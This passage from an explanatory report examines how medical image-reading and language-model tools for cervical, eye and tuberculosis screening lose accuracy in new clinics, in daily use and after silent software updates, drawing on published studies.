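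The Bolivian patients entered the study through HPV tests instead, which may have made their images easier to classify. Only 15 of the 88 women had precancer or cancer, so the 0.79 is uncertain. The model's ability to recognise normal images had also hardly improved. The study is therefore evidence that a new camera can badly reduce a model's accuracy, but weaker evidence that geography matters less.

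Retraining the model on images taken with the phone reduced its errors. After the researchers added images of 65 women, including 13 with precancer or cancer, the model put 65.7% of test images in the wrong class. With 350 women, including 70 with precancer or cancer, the error rate was 27.8%, and most of the remaining errors confused neighbouring classes. Retraining on even a few hundred women is difficult because someone must establish the correct answer for each of them, usually with a biopsy or an expert's review, and many of the clinics that would need to retrain a model have neither.

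The model also gave nearly the same score to repeated pictures of the same woman, even when they were taken with the phone it had not been trained for. A nurse who doubted a wrong result and took a second photograph would probably get the same wrong result, and might be reassured that the two matched.

A similar tool, also called Automated Visual Evaluation, lost accuracy even though its developers had trained it on images from cheap smartphones. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* reports a sensitivity of 85% for precancer and cancer among women at eight public health facilities in Zambia. Phiri and Parham, in *Performance of an artificial intelligence-based tool for cervical precancer screening*, tested what was apparently the same tool during routine screening in Malawi, Rwanda, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and found a sensitivity of 60.1% when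 judged against biopsies. The earlier figure came from the project that had trained the model, so it was likely to be too high.

A large loss of accuracy after a move doesn't by itself make a tool worse than current practice. This tool was still much better at finding disease than the naked-eye exam, VIA, which caught only 36.6% of cases. But its specificity was lower, at 81.9% against VIA's 94.2%, so among 1,000 women without precancer it would wrongly flag 181, compared with 58 for VIA. An HPV test caught 90.4% of cases with about as many false alarms as the AI tool, so whether the tool is worth using depends partly on whether the clinic can get HPV tests.

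### Eye screening in Punjab and Chandigarh

Commercial products can also fail in a new clinic, even some that regulators have approved. In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, and screeners look for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to have their software tested in northern India. One company declined, and a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped out after an interim analysis found that its specificity was low.

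The other three products graded photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people with diabetes. An optometrist took the photographs with a low-cost camera, without drops to widen the pupils. The products' specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, although the human grader used as the reference standard found retinopathy in only 133. The best product overall had 96% specificity but 68% sensitivity, well below the 85% benchmark the FDA had set for an earlier trial of another product.

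All three products processed the same photographs, so the setting alone can't explain such a wide range. The product that flagged nearly everyone also caught about 98% of the diseased eyes. Its threshold may have been too low for this camera, in which case a higher one might have fixed the problem. But its scores may also have been useless on these images, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

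The team chose the best product, and its developers spent four months adding functions such as grading disease severity. An optometrist then used it on 686 eyes of 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab's Moga district from February to June 2022. The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for detecting any retinopathy.

These figures contradict the paper's own counts. Human graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes, so a sensitivity of 99.6% would mean the software correctly flagged 188 of them. It flagged only 124 eyes in total, so its sensitivity could not have been higher than 124/189, or 66%, even if every flag was correct.

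The likeliest explanation is that someone swapped the two classes and treated healthy eyes as the positive ones. The graders considered 636 of the eyes readable, and the following reconstruction for those eyes fits all the published accuracy figures for retinopathy:

| | Graders found retinopathy | Graders found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the eye | 119 | 2 | 121 |
| Software cleared the eye | 65 | 450 | 515 |
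| Total | 184 | 452 | 636 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result | The paper's label for this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 119/184 | 64.7% | Specificity |
| Specificity | 450/452 | 99.6% | Sensitivity |
| Share of flags that are right | 119/121 | 98.3% | Share of clearances that are right |
| Share of clearances that are right | 450/515 | 87.4% | Share of flags that are right |

The totals of 184 and 121 are below the published 189 and 124, probably because those include a few eyes outside the 636.

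With the classes labelled correctly, sensitivity was about 65%, slightly lower than in the first test, and specificity had improved. Duggal and colleagues instead suggest that retraining raised sensitivity from 68% to 99.6%, and that cataracts may have lowered specificity from 96% to 65%. Neither change happened. A health official reading the published figures would expect the software to miss one diseased eye in 250, but it probably missed about one in three.

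Many of the missed eyes had mild disease. The software caught 79% of retinopathy cases serious enough to need a specialist, but only nine of the 34 eyes with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the central retina that can threaten sight.

Like SAKHI, the software graded photographs that people could not read. Human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, and the software recognised four of them (8%). Cataracts clouded 21 of the 50, and the software treated all 21 as gradable.

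The photographs improved during the project. At first, 26% of images were ungradable because of uncontrolled lighting and power problems. The team sealed windows to make a darkroom, where patients' pupils widened naturally, and reinforced the equipment, which cut the ungradable share to 4.4%. The optometrist also gained experience. Agreement on retinopathy between the software and the human graders rose from 0 in February to 0.71 in June, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The company did not retrain the software in those months, so better photographs probably explain much of the rise, although monthly figures from a few hundred patients are bound to fluctuate.

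Even accurate readings would have helped few of these patients. Of the 64 people the health centre referred to an eye specialist, only nine are known to have acted on the referral, and five of them went to facilities without eye care.

### Tuberculosis on chest X-rays

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than the cervical and eye tools, often against laboratory tests of sputum, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the image. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 products on the same 1,032 X-rays from a mobile screening programme in Vietnam. The three best products had an AUROC of 0.82, and the worst had 0.50, the same as guessing.

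The researchers also set each product's threshold to match an expert human reader's sensitivity of 95.5%. Six of the products then had about the same specificity as the expert. The expert's specificity was only 42%, so the expert had also flagged more than half of the people without tuberculosis.

Past tuberculosis caused the most consistent problem. Six of the seven best products did significantly worse on people who had previously had the disease. The AUROC for one product, qXR, was 0.86 for people without past tuberculosis and 0.73 for people with it. For another, JF CXR-1, it fell from 0.82 to 0.66. Healed tuberculosis often leaves scars that resemble active disease. The laboratory test may make the problem look slightly worse than it is, since it can stay positive for months after successful treatment.

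Accuracy differed by age and by X-ray machine more for some products than for others. CAD4TB, one of the oldest products, had an AUROC of 0.86 for people under 55 and 0.79 for older people, while qXR and several others showed no significant difference by age. ChestEye's AUROC was 0.77 on one make of X-ray machine and 0.65 on the other. The three best products had smaller gaps between machines, which could be due to chance. The largest was qXR's, at 0.85 and 0.78. The comparison between machines isn't entirely fair, because 19% of the people X-rayed on one had tuberculosis and only 6% on the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

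A later comparison covered five products and seven countries: India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. The 3,927 adults in the analysis had come to outpatient clinics with a cough lasting at least two weeks, and laboratories tested their sputum. The World Health Organization's minimum target for this kind of test is 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity. Three of the products met that target with a single threshold for all seven countries. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, at 73.8%.

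CAD4TB's accuracy varied widely between countries. At the common threshold, it caught 95.5% of cases in the best country and 80% in Tanzania. For Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, the researchers could raise the threshold until sensitivity fell to 90%, which brought specificity to between 77% and 81%. In Tanzania, they had to lower the threshold to reach 90% sensitivity, and specificity dropped to 48%. Three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with tuberculosis had low levels of bacteria in their sputum, compared with fewer than half across all the countries, so their disease may have left fainter marks on the X-rays.

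The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave each group of patients its own threshold, again set to catch 90% of cases with CAD4TB:

| Group | Specificity | Unneeded sputum tests per 1,000 people without tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.8% | 262 |
| Men | 73.0% | 270 |
| Women | 63.8% | 362 |
| People with past tuberculosis | 58.2% | 418 |
| People with HIV | 46.0% | 540 |

In people with HIV, tuberculosis often involves few bacteria and causes little visible change in the lungs. At this sensitivity, none of the five products exceeded 53% specificity in people with HIV. Diabetes made little difference to the products' performance.

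However, a country's mix of patients doesn't fully predict how well the software will work there. South Africa had many patients with HIV or past tuberculosis, yet CAD4TB met the target there even with the common threshold. Human readers also have trouble with these patients' X-rays, so a clinic without a radiologist may still benefit from the software. Developers often release new versions, and each of these results applies only to the version tested.

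### What the more portable systems have in common

The tuberculosis results are also the best evidence that image models can stay accurate in new settings. Several products matched an expert in Vietnam, and three met an international target on combined results from seven countries in Africa and Asia. The prostate cancer models from the first section kept their accuracy on tissue from Iraq, and Google's eye-screening model did well at two large eye hospitals in India.

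An even better result comes from Uganda, where health workers took portable X-rays of 52,835 people, whether or not they had symptoms. *Performance of Universal and Stratified Computer-Aided Detection Thresholds* gives an estimated AUROC of 0.92 for qXR, compared with 0.82 in Vietnam. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

The Ugandan figure depends on an assumption, though. The researchers requested sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 382 cases. They assumed that 0.1% of the other 43,886 people also had tuberculosis, or about 44 missed cases. On that assumption, roughly 90% of all cases scored at least 0.1. If the true rate was 0.5%, about 219 cases were missed, and the share drops to 64%. The task was also easier than in the seven-country comparison, because most people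 in a general population have clear lungs, while everyone in the clinics had a persistent cough.

The more portable systems used images from fairly standard procedures. The Swedish team scanned the Iraqi prostate slides itself, and technicians take chest X-rays in much the same way in many countries. A midwife who holds a phone in one hand and a speculum in the other will produce much more varied images. In Punjab, agreement rose as the photographs improved, which suggests that a clinic can make a model more accurate without changing the software.

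The size of the training set seems to matter less than its variety. SAKHI's 102 images were too few, but the model that Ahmed and colleagues tested had 17,013 and still failed on images from an unfamiliar phone. Adding images from that phone helped, even when they came from other countries. A health ministry could therefore avoid some of these failures by buying the camera the developers used, or by asking them to add images from its own camera to the training data before launch.

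Neither step can remove the limits on accuracy that come from the patients themselves. A local threshold worked well in South Africa because the scores still separated most sick people from healthy ones, and only the original threshold was wrong. For people with HIV, the X-ray often contains too little information, so lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms. A clinic with enough laboratory tests could skip the software for these patients and test their sputum regardless of the X-ray result.

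## How can an accurate system fail in the daily work of a clinic?

Google's eye-screening model has a better record than most image-reading systems described so far. It did well at two large eye hospitals in India, and *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) found it about as accurate as retina specialists at nine primary care sites in Thailand. But nurses who used it in Thai clinics had problems largely unrelated to how well it read a clear photograph.

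### Eleven clinics in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai used the model to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Over eight months, the Google team regularly visited the clinics to watch screenings and interview the nurses about the work. A study of the model's accuracy ran at the same time, with patients who had agreed to take part.

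Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Before the model arrived, a nurse photographed each patient's eyes and formed a first opinion, but most could not tell how severe any disease was. One told Beede and colleagues that she could recognise an abnormal eye but didn't "know what to call it". Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and heard back within days, or occasionally hours. A patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result.

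With the model, the same patient would in principle get a result in under ten minutes. The nurses also hoped to learn from its readings and to show them to the doctors who, as one nurse put it, "don't believe us."

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated at having to refer people whose eyes seemed healthy. Some tried to retake or edit the photographs, which sometimes wasted their time. Brightening a dark photograph is also risky, because it may get the image past the filter but cannot restore detail that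 the camera never recorded.

The internet connection also caused delays, because the model ran on remote servers and nurses had to upload every image. One nurse said that patients had been in the clinic since 6 a.m., but the staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. A slow connection had probably done little harm under the old system, because nurses emailed most photographs long after the patients had gone home. Now that the images were read during the visit, everyone in the queue had to wait for the upload.

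When the system worked, nurses could immediately refer a patient with signs of disease. Emma Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede said patients cared more about how their visit went than about whether a person or a computer read the images. Observation and interviews can help explain why nurses edit photographs, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often nurses do this.

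*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that Google could have prevented these failures by studying the clinics' work before introducing the model. The rejection rate, which was above a fifth, was predictable. A Thai article, *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008), had warned that up to 30% of photographs taken without drops to widen the pupils might be unreadable. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* reports that the national programme, which began in 2013, still works without drops. The nurses' reactions were harder to predict without observing the clinics. The Google team discovered them before a wider launch, but after patients had already made unnecessary trips.

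### What a strict quality filter costs

SAKHI, the cervical screening device from the previous section, had no quality filter and showed a green light for women whose images nobody could read. But a strict filter turns away many patients whose images the model would have classified correctly.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for eye disease, of whom 100 need a specialist. Of their photographs, 800 are clear, 150 are poor and 50 are unusable. Disease is equally common in each group. On clear photographs, the model catches 95% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. On poor ones, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. A strict filter accepts only clear photographs, while a loose one also accepts poor ones. The clinic sends everyone with a flagged or rejected photograph to a hospital.

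| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Sensitivity on accepted photographs | 95% | 89% |
| Sick patients wrongly cleared | 4 | 10 |
| Healthy patients sent to the hospital | 216 | 108 |
| Sick patients who see a specialist if everyone goes | 96 | 90 |
| Sick patients who see a specialist if all flagged patients go, but only 40% of those with rejected images | 84 | 87 |

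If everyone makes the journey, the strict filter finds six more sick patients but causes 108 more unnecessary trips. If most people with rejected photographs stay at home, it finds fewer sick patients. They have less reason to go than flagged patients, because nobody has told them that they may be ill. A developer who reports accuracy only on accepted photographs would still prefer the strict filter, because that figure excludes patients whose photographs were rejected.

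People disagree about which photographs are readable, so no cut-off will satisfy everyone. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, one grader judged 105 images ungradable. A second grader considered 46 of them readable and found no retinopathy in 34 of those. The second grader may have been right about those 34, or may have missed disease that the images didn't show.

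Records from Scotland suggest that the Thai nurses' concern about unnecessary referrals was reasonable. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again, so about one in seven of those with readable images had retinopathy. Scottish patients may differ from Thai ones, and some of the disease may have developed between the two screenings. Still, a clinic that referred everyone with ungradable images would mostly be referring people without retinopathy, though it would miss some cases if it referred none of them.

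Google responded by changing the study's rules. In Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede explains that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This spared some of them a journey, but they again had to wait for a scarce specialist. In the invented clinic, a specialist would have to review 200 sets of photographs under the strict filter, rather than all 1,000 as under the old system, but one patient in five would again go home without a result.

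### From a correct reading to treatment

A correct reading helps save a patient's sight only if someone then treats the disease. Patients can drop out at any of several steps between the eye photograph and treatment. The table starts with 1,000 people who come to a clinic with eye disease that needs treatment. The percentages are invented, and each is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

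| Step | What has to happen | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The nurse takes a readable photograph | 80% | 800 |
| Upload | The result arrives before the patient leaves | 90% | 720 |
| Reading | The model flags the disease | 95% | 684 |
| Trust | The nurse believes the flag and tells the patient | 95% | 650 |
| Referral | The patient gets an appointment | 90% | 585 |
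| Travel | The patient goes to the hospital | 36% | 211 |
| Treatment | The hospital treats the disease in time | 80% | 168 |

Most of these steps look fairly reliable, yet only 168 people, or about 17%, benefit. A perfect model would raise the total to 177. Getting half of the referred patients to the hospital, up from 36%, would raise it to 234. If paying for transport achieved that, it would help more people than improving the model's accuracy.

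Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one describes the people still in the process at that step. A health official who took the upload figure from one country and the travel figure from another could get a misleading total, because patients willing to wait for a slow upload may also be more willing to travel. The table also assumes that people who drop out get no care elsewhere, but in Thailand some patients with rejected images presumably did reach a specialist.

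Travel is often the weakest step, as in Punjab, where only nine of 64 referred patients are known to have acted on the referral. Faster results seem to help. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a randomised trial with 2,378 people in diabetic eye screening programmes at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Half had AI-supported screening with immediate counselling, and the rest had standard screening. Among patients who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group.

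This is good evidence that the whole package worked, because people were randomly assigned to receive it. It doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Same-day counselling might have persuaded some people by itself, although without a quick reading the staff would have had no result to discuss. In the invented clinic, if attendance were 18% instead of 36%, the number of people who benefit would fall from 168 to 84. An AI system that rejects one photograph in five could therefore still do more good than a slower service that reads them all.

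The hospital also has to be able to act on a warning. In a 2026 Think Global Health essay, a doctor who ran obstetrics at a rural Cambodian hospital recalls a woman who bled heavily after giving birth in 2016 but survived. A colleague had tried to stop the bleeding for more than two hours before phoning for help. The doctor argues that software might have marked the woman as high risk, but that the staff already knew something was wrong, and the hospital had never made clear when the midwife should call someone more senior.

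One case can't show how common this is, but the principle behind it is an old one in public health. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician cites the Wilson and Jungner criteria, a standard set of conditions for screening programmes. Under these criteria, facilities for diagnosis and treatment should exist before screening begins.

### What frontline workers make of the software

Trust is the hardest figure in the table to estimate, because it depends on what health workers believe the software can do. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, about these beliefs. The workers, all women, visit homes, give basic care and advice, and refer people to clinics.

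The interviews took place by phone between June and August 2020. Each woman first watched a short video in which a health worker points a phone camera at a sick baby and a fictional app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes. The baby's mother welcomed the app in one version and distrusted it in the other, but the women's answers did not differ significantly between versions.

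None of the women could say what artificial intelligence was. Seventeen said they would trust the app, and six would believe it over their own diagnosis. Fifteen were confident they would notice a wrong result, and one thought she might not.

Twelve workers said they would rerun the app if they doubted a result, and some would keep going until it gave the diagnosis they believed. Suppose the app is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent from one photograph to the next. A worker who wrongly believes that a baby is healthy, and runs the app up to three times, then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one result that matches her belief. If the app instead makes the same error every time, rerunning it only wastes time, and in either case she doesn't find out whether she or the app was right.

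Some errors might also stay hidden from families. Three women said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them, because villagers might stop trusting them. One planned to say she suddenly felt ill and would come back later. Ten were willing to enter a correction into the app, but five were not, and one of these said the typing would add to her workload. Sixteen raised practical problems such as slow data, no coverage or a flat battery.

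These are predictions about an imaginary app, from women recruited by a local partner organisation. Four of them didn't own a smartphone, and ten had used one for a year or less. Okolo and colleagues doubt the women's confidence and think it more likely that they would accept the app's output. The Thai nurses, who used a real system, did resist it, but they had more medical training. They also mostly resisted when it would not read an image, which anyone can see on the screen, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one.

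Explaining the diagnosis may not solve the problem, because a health worker who misreads the explanation could become more confident in a wrong result. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried out explanations of AI results with community health workers in rural India. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a later study of training for such workers, reports that the workers widely misinterpreted even simple visual explanations.

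*AI in Global Health* (Ismail and Kumar, 2021) analysed scientific papers and reports on AI for frontline health, and drew on three years of fieldwork with women health workers and women from marginalised communities in Delhi. In a talk the same year, *Human-Centered Design of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Frontline Health*, Neha Kumar warned that AI can add to the work of frontline staff, many of whom are women. Retaking photographs for the Thai system's filter was one example. Designers may overlook the extra time nurses spend on a system when they count the time it saves specialists.

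Developers in poorer countries report similar problems. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 11 AI researchers and ten people from small companies, across 13 countries. One described a system with 99% accuracy whose usefulness was "just not that much". Interviewees wanted local experts to check AI outputs, but said that many developers and regulators lacked training in AI ethics and governance. All 21 came from projects that received money from one Canadian funder, and none took part as frontline staff. Their agreement with the nurses is useful because they had a professional interest in the technology's success, but they could not describe a working day in a clinic at first hand.

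### Are these just start-up problems?

Supporters of medical AI can reply that any new system has trouble at first, and that the Thai failures have ordinary remedies. Google changed the referral rule during the study. Its team also began designing new ways to work with local medical staff, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, and considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect images. Clinics can also take better photographs, as the one in Punjab did with its makeshift darkroom.

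Google also seems to have learned from the experience. Its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to design AI around people and test it in real clinics, and reports that the system had by then screened more than 200,000 patients. The company later reported more than 600,000 screenings, and Google Research says patients at partner clinics now receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. The system probably would not have spread so far if patients still had to queue from dawn.

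These figures support part of the reply, since a diagnosis in two minutes means that slow uploads can be avoided, at least in the best clinics. But the number of screenings measures only use, as the popularity of Kerala's online ration card applications did. It doesn't show how many images the system rejected, how many patients travelled unnecessarily or how many received treatment.

There is little evidence on how often images are rejected. Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in the Thai accuracy trial, which suggests that rejections can be fairly rare in good conditions, but that the same system can still reject more than a third of images. The trial finished screening patients in March 2020, a month before Beede and colleagues published their study, so it can't show whether later changes helped.

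Redesign also works better on some steps than on others. A developer can add a lamp, an offline version or a second reader, but cannot change the distance to the hospital or the number of eye surgeons, which remain problems long after the start-up period. At a Harvard panel on *Deploying AI in Global Health*, one speaker argued that a chatbot could not solve underfunding, understaffing or unreliable supplies. The Tanzanian trial, where patients got a quick result and counselling on the spot, is about the best case for redesign so far. Even there, nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist had not attended a specialist clinic eight weeks later.

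## How does performance fall after launch without anyone noticing?

The Thai nurses could see when the eye-screening model rejected a photograph, but staff get no such sign when a tool's performance falls silently after launch. This can happen in four ways. A supplier may update the software. The inputs may change if the clinic buys a new X-ray machine, a lens wears out or new staff take the pictures. The patients may change, or the disease may become rarer or more common. Health workers may also stop using the tool or use it in ways its designers didn't expect.

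Updates are the best documented of these, because researchers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare the results.

### An update that moves the scale

The scale of a model's scores can change independently of its accuracy. Suppose a tuberculosis model gives two people with the disease scores of 70 and 50, and two healthy people scores of 45 and 20. With a threshold of 40, it catches both cases and raises one false alarm. A new version gives the same four people scores of 60, 35, 15 and 5. It separates the sick from the healthy more clearly, and a threshold of 25 would catch both cases with no false alarms. But a clinic that keeps its threshold at 40 now misses the second case. The AUROC can't reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

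CAD4TB, one of the tuberculosis products described earlier, scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and its developer updates it every year. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 5, 6 and 7 on X-rays of 9,912 people from a mobile screening camp in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The camp had used version 5, and the team later ran the other two on the stored images. Laboratory tests of sputum had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people.

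The three versions ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. But they spread their scores very differently, so a fixed threshold of 40 gave very different results:

| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| People sent for a sputum test | 2,676 (27.0%) | 4,550 (45.9%) | 1,021 (10.3%) |
| Known cases found | 79 | 88 | 66 |
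| Known cases missed | 20 (20.2%) | 11 (11.1%) | 33 (33.3%) |
| Known cases per 100 people sent | 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

A programme that moved from version 5 to version 6 without changing its threshold would send 1,874 more people for tests and find nine more cases. Laboratory staff would certainly notice the extra tests. Moving from version 5 to version 7 is more dangerous because it would look like progress. The programme would need 1,655 fewer tests, and the share of tests that found tuberculosis would more than double, but 13 more people with the disease would go home untested. The only bad sign would be a fall in cases found from 79 to 66, which could also mean that tuberculosis was becoming rarer.

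To make the versions comparable, Fehr and colleagues found the threshold at which each version's sensitivity came closest to a radiologist's 80.8%. These thresholds were 40 for version 5, 47 for version 6 and 20 for version 7. Even at its own threshold, version 7 found the same 79 cases in this camp as version 5 but would have sent 3,321 people for tests instead of 2,676.

The number of cases each version missed is unknown. The camp asked for sputum only from people who had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5, which left out 4,318 people. Another 618 could not produce a sample, so about half of the participants had no test result. The missing results matter because almost 80% of the confirmed cases in this camp had no symptoms, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis software by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026).

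The missing tests also bias the comparison towards version 5. If it gave a low score to someone who had tuberculosis but no symptoms, that person is not among the 99 known cases, so the comparison omits both this error and any later version's correct high score. The published rates imply that version 7, at a threshold of 20, would have flagged at least 500 people whom the camp never asked for sputum, some of whom may have been ill. An earlier paper on the same camp, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, recommends that programmes choose a threshold by running a pilot in which everyone gives sputum.

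### Does the same thing happen when the new version is better?

Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on 12,890 X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Version 7 was clearly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.82 for version 6. But at a fixed threshold of 60, sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%, or about 170 more missed cases among the 4,308 people in the sample who had tuberculosis. Lowering version 7's threshold to 44 would have kept sensitivity at 91.5% while still wrongly flagging fewer people than version 6 did.

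Qin and colleagues also compared two versions of qXR and found that its scoring scale hardly changed. At a threshold of 50, the old version caught 93.0% of cases, while the new one caught 92.5% and led to fewer unneeded tests. A programme that had updated qXR without trouble might reasonably but wrongly expect a CAD4TB update to be just as safe.

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two CAD4TB versions on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. Version 7 was again more accurate. To catch 90% of cases, a programme needed a threshold of about 52 on version 6 and 21 on version 7. In Dhaka the equivalent thresholds were 62 and 50. Programmes switching to version 7 would therefore have had to lower the threshold by about 31 points in southern Africa but 12 in Dhaka, so a single conversion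 table from the supplier would not have worked for both.

A software update can also shift a product's scores upwards. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a product by the South Korean company Lunit on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At the old threshold of 0.217, the new version required 570 more tests than the old one and found 17 more cases. At a threshold of 0.480, it found the same 253 cases in number as the old version but required 65 more tests. The new version's AUROC was slightly higher, but the improvement came at thresholds a screening programme would be unlikely to use.

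All four comparisons used stored images, and none describes a programme that kept an old threshold after a software update. They show how much harm the mistake could do, but not how often anyone makes it. The mistake would be easy to make, because developers treat the details of their updates as trade secrets. A programme can't tell from a version number whether an update changes the scores or only makes the software faster.

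### When a supplier replaces a language model

A programme that runs X-ray software on its own computer may be able to delay an update until it has found a new threshold. Clinics have less control over a tool built on a hosted language model, because the tool sends a patient's notes to the supplier's computers and the supplier decides which model processes them.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In product drift, the supplier replaces or removes the model. In version drift, the supplier keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example by adding a safety filter.

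A developer can replace an AI model soon after a trial has tested it. Between April and July 2025, a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run AI Consult, a tool that checks health workers' notes during a visit. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Any clinic still using GPT-4o will have to switch to a model that the trial did not test. The trial report, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describes its results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed measure of what such tools can do.

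OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models before switching. A clinic that did this would see where the answers differ, but someone with medical knowledge would still have to judge which are right.

A clinic can prepare for an announced shutdown, but it may not notice when a supplier changes the model behind its software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine suppliers disclose about changes to their models. Software sometimes requests a model by an alias, a name that the supplier can point at a newer model at any time. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases. All nine suppliers also offered dated or numbered versions, which are safer to build on, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the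 model answering requests was the one the supplier had tested for safety. Six had terms of use that might restrict independent testing.

Language models can have a scale problem similar to that of the X-ray software. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models rate research papers submitted to an AI conference from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 meant acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. On another 57 papers, the gap was 44 points, although the two versions ranked the papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order). Telling both models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap.

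Rating research papers is different from rating patients, but a medical tool could work in the same way. Suppose it uses a language model to rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 4, and alerts a doctor at 3 or above. If a new model gives a 2 to many patients who would previously have got a 3, the doctor will no longer be alerted about them, even if the model still ranks the sickest patients first.

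Studies that put the same medical questions to different versions of chatbots have found that some answers improved and others got worse. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers asked chatbots about 12 patient scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the new answers were further from medical guidelines than the old ones. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek improved between 2025 and 2026, while Perplexity's answers became easier to read but less useful to doctors.

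An average can hide opposite changes in performance. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, a pilot on cervical disease, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the reference answer in about 70% of cases and ChatGPT-5 in 65%. ChatGPT-5 did better on precancer but worse on cancer, where agreement fell from 71% to 43%. Judging by the percentages, there were only seven cancer cases, so the fall amounts to two patients and could easily be due to chance.

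Language models can also give different answers to the same question without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the model. This variation may explain some of the changes in the thyroid study. These medical studies used written questions and cases, so they don't show whether any patient received worse care after an update.

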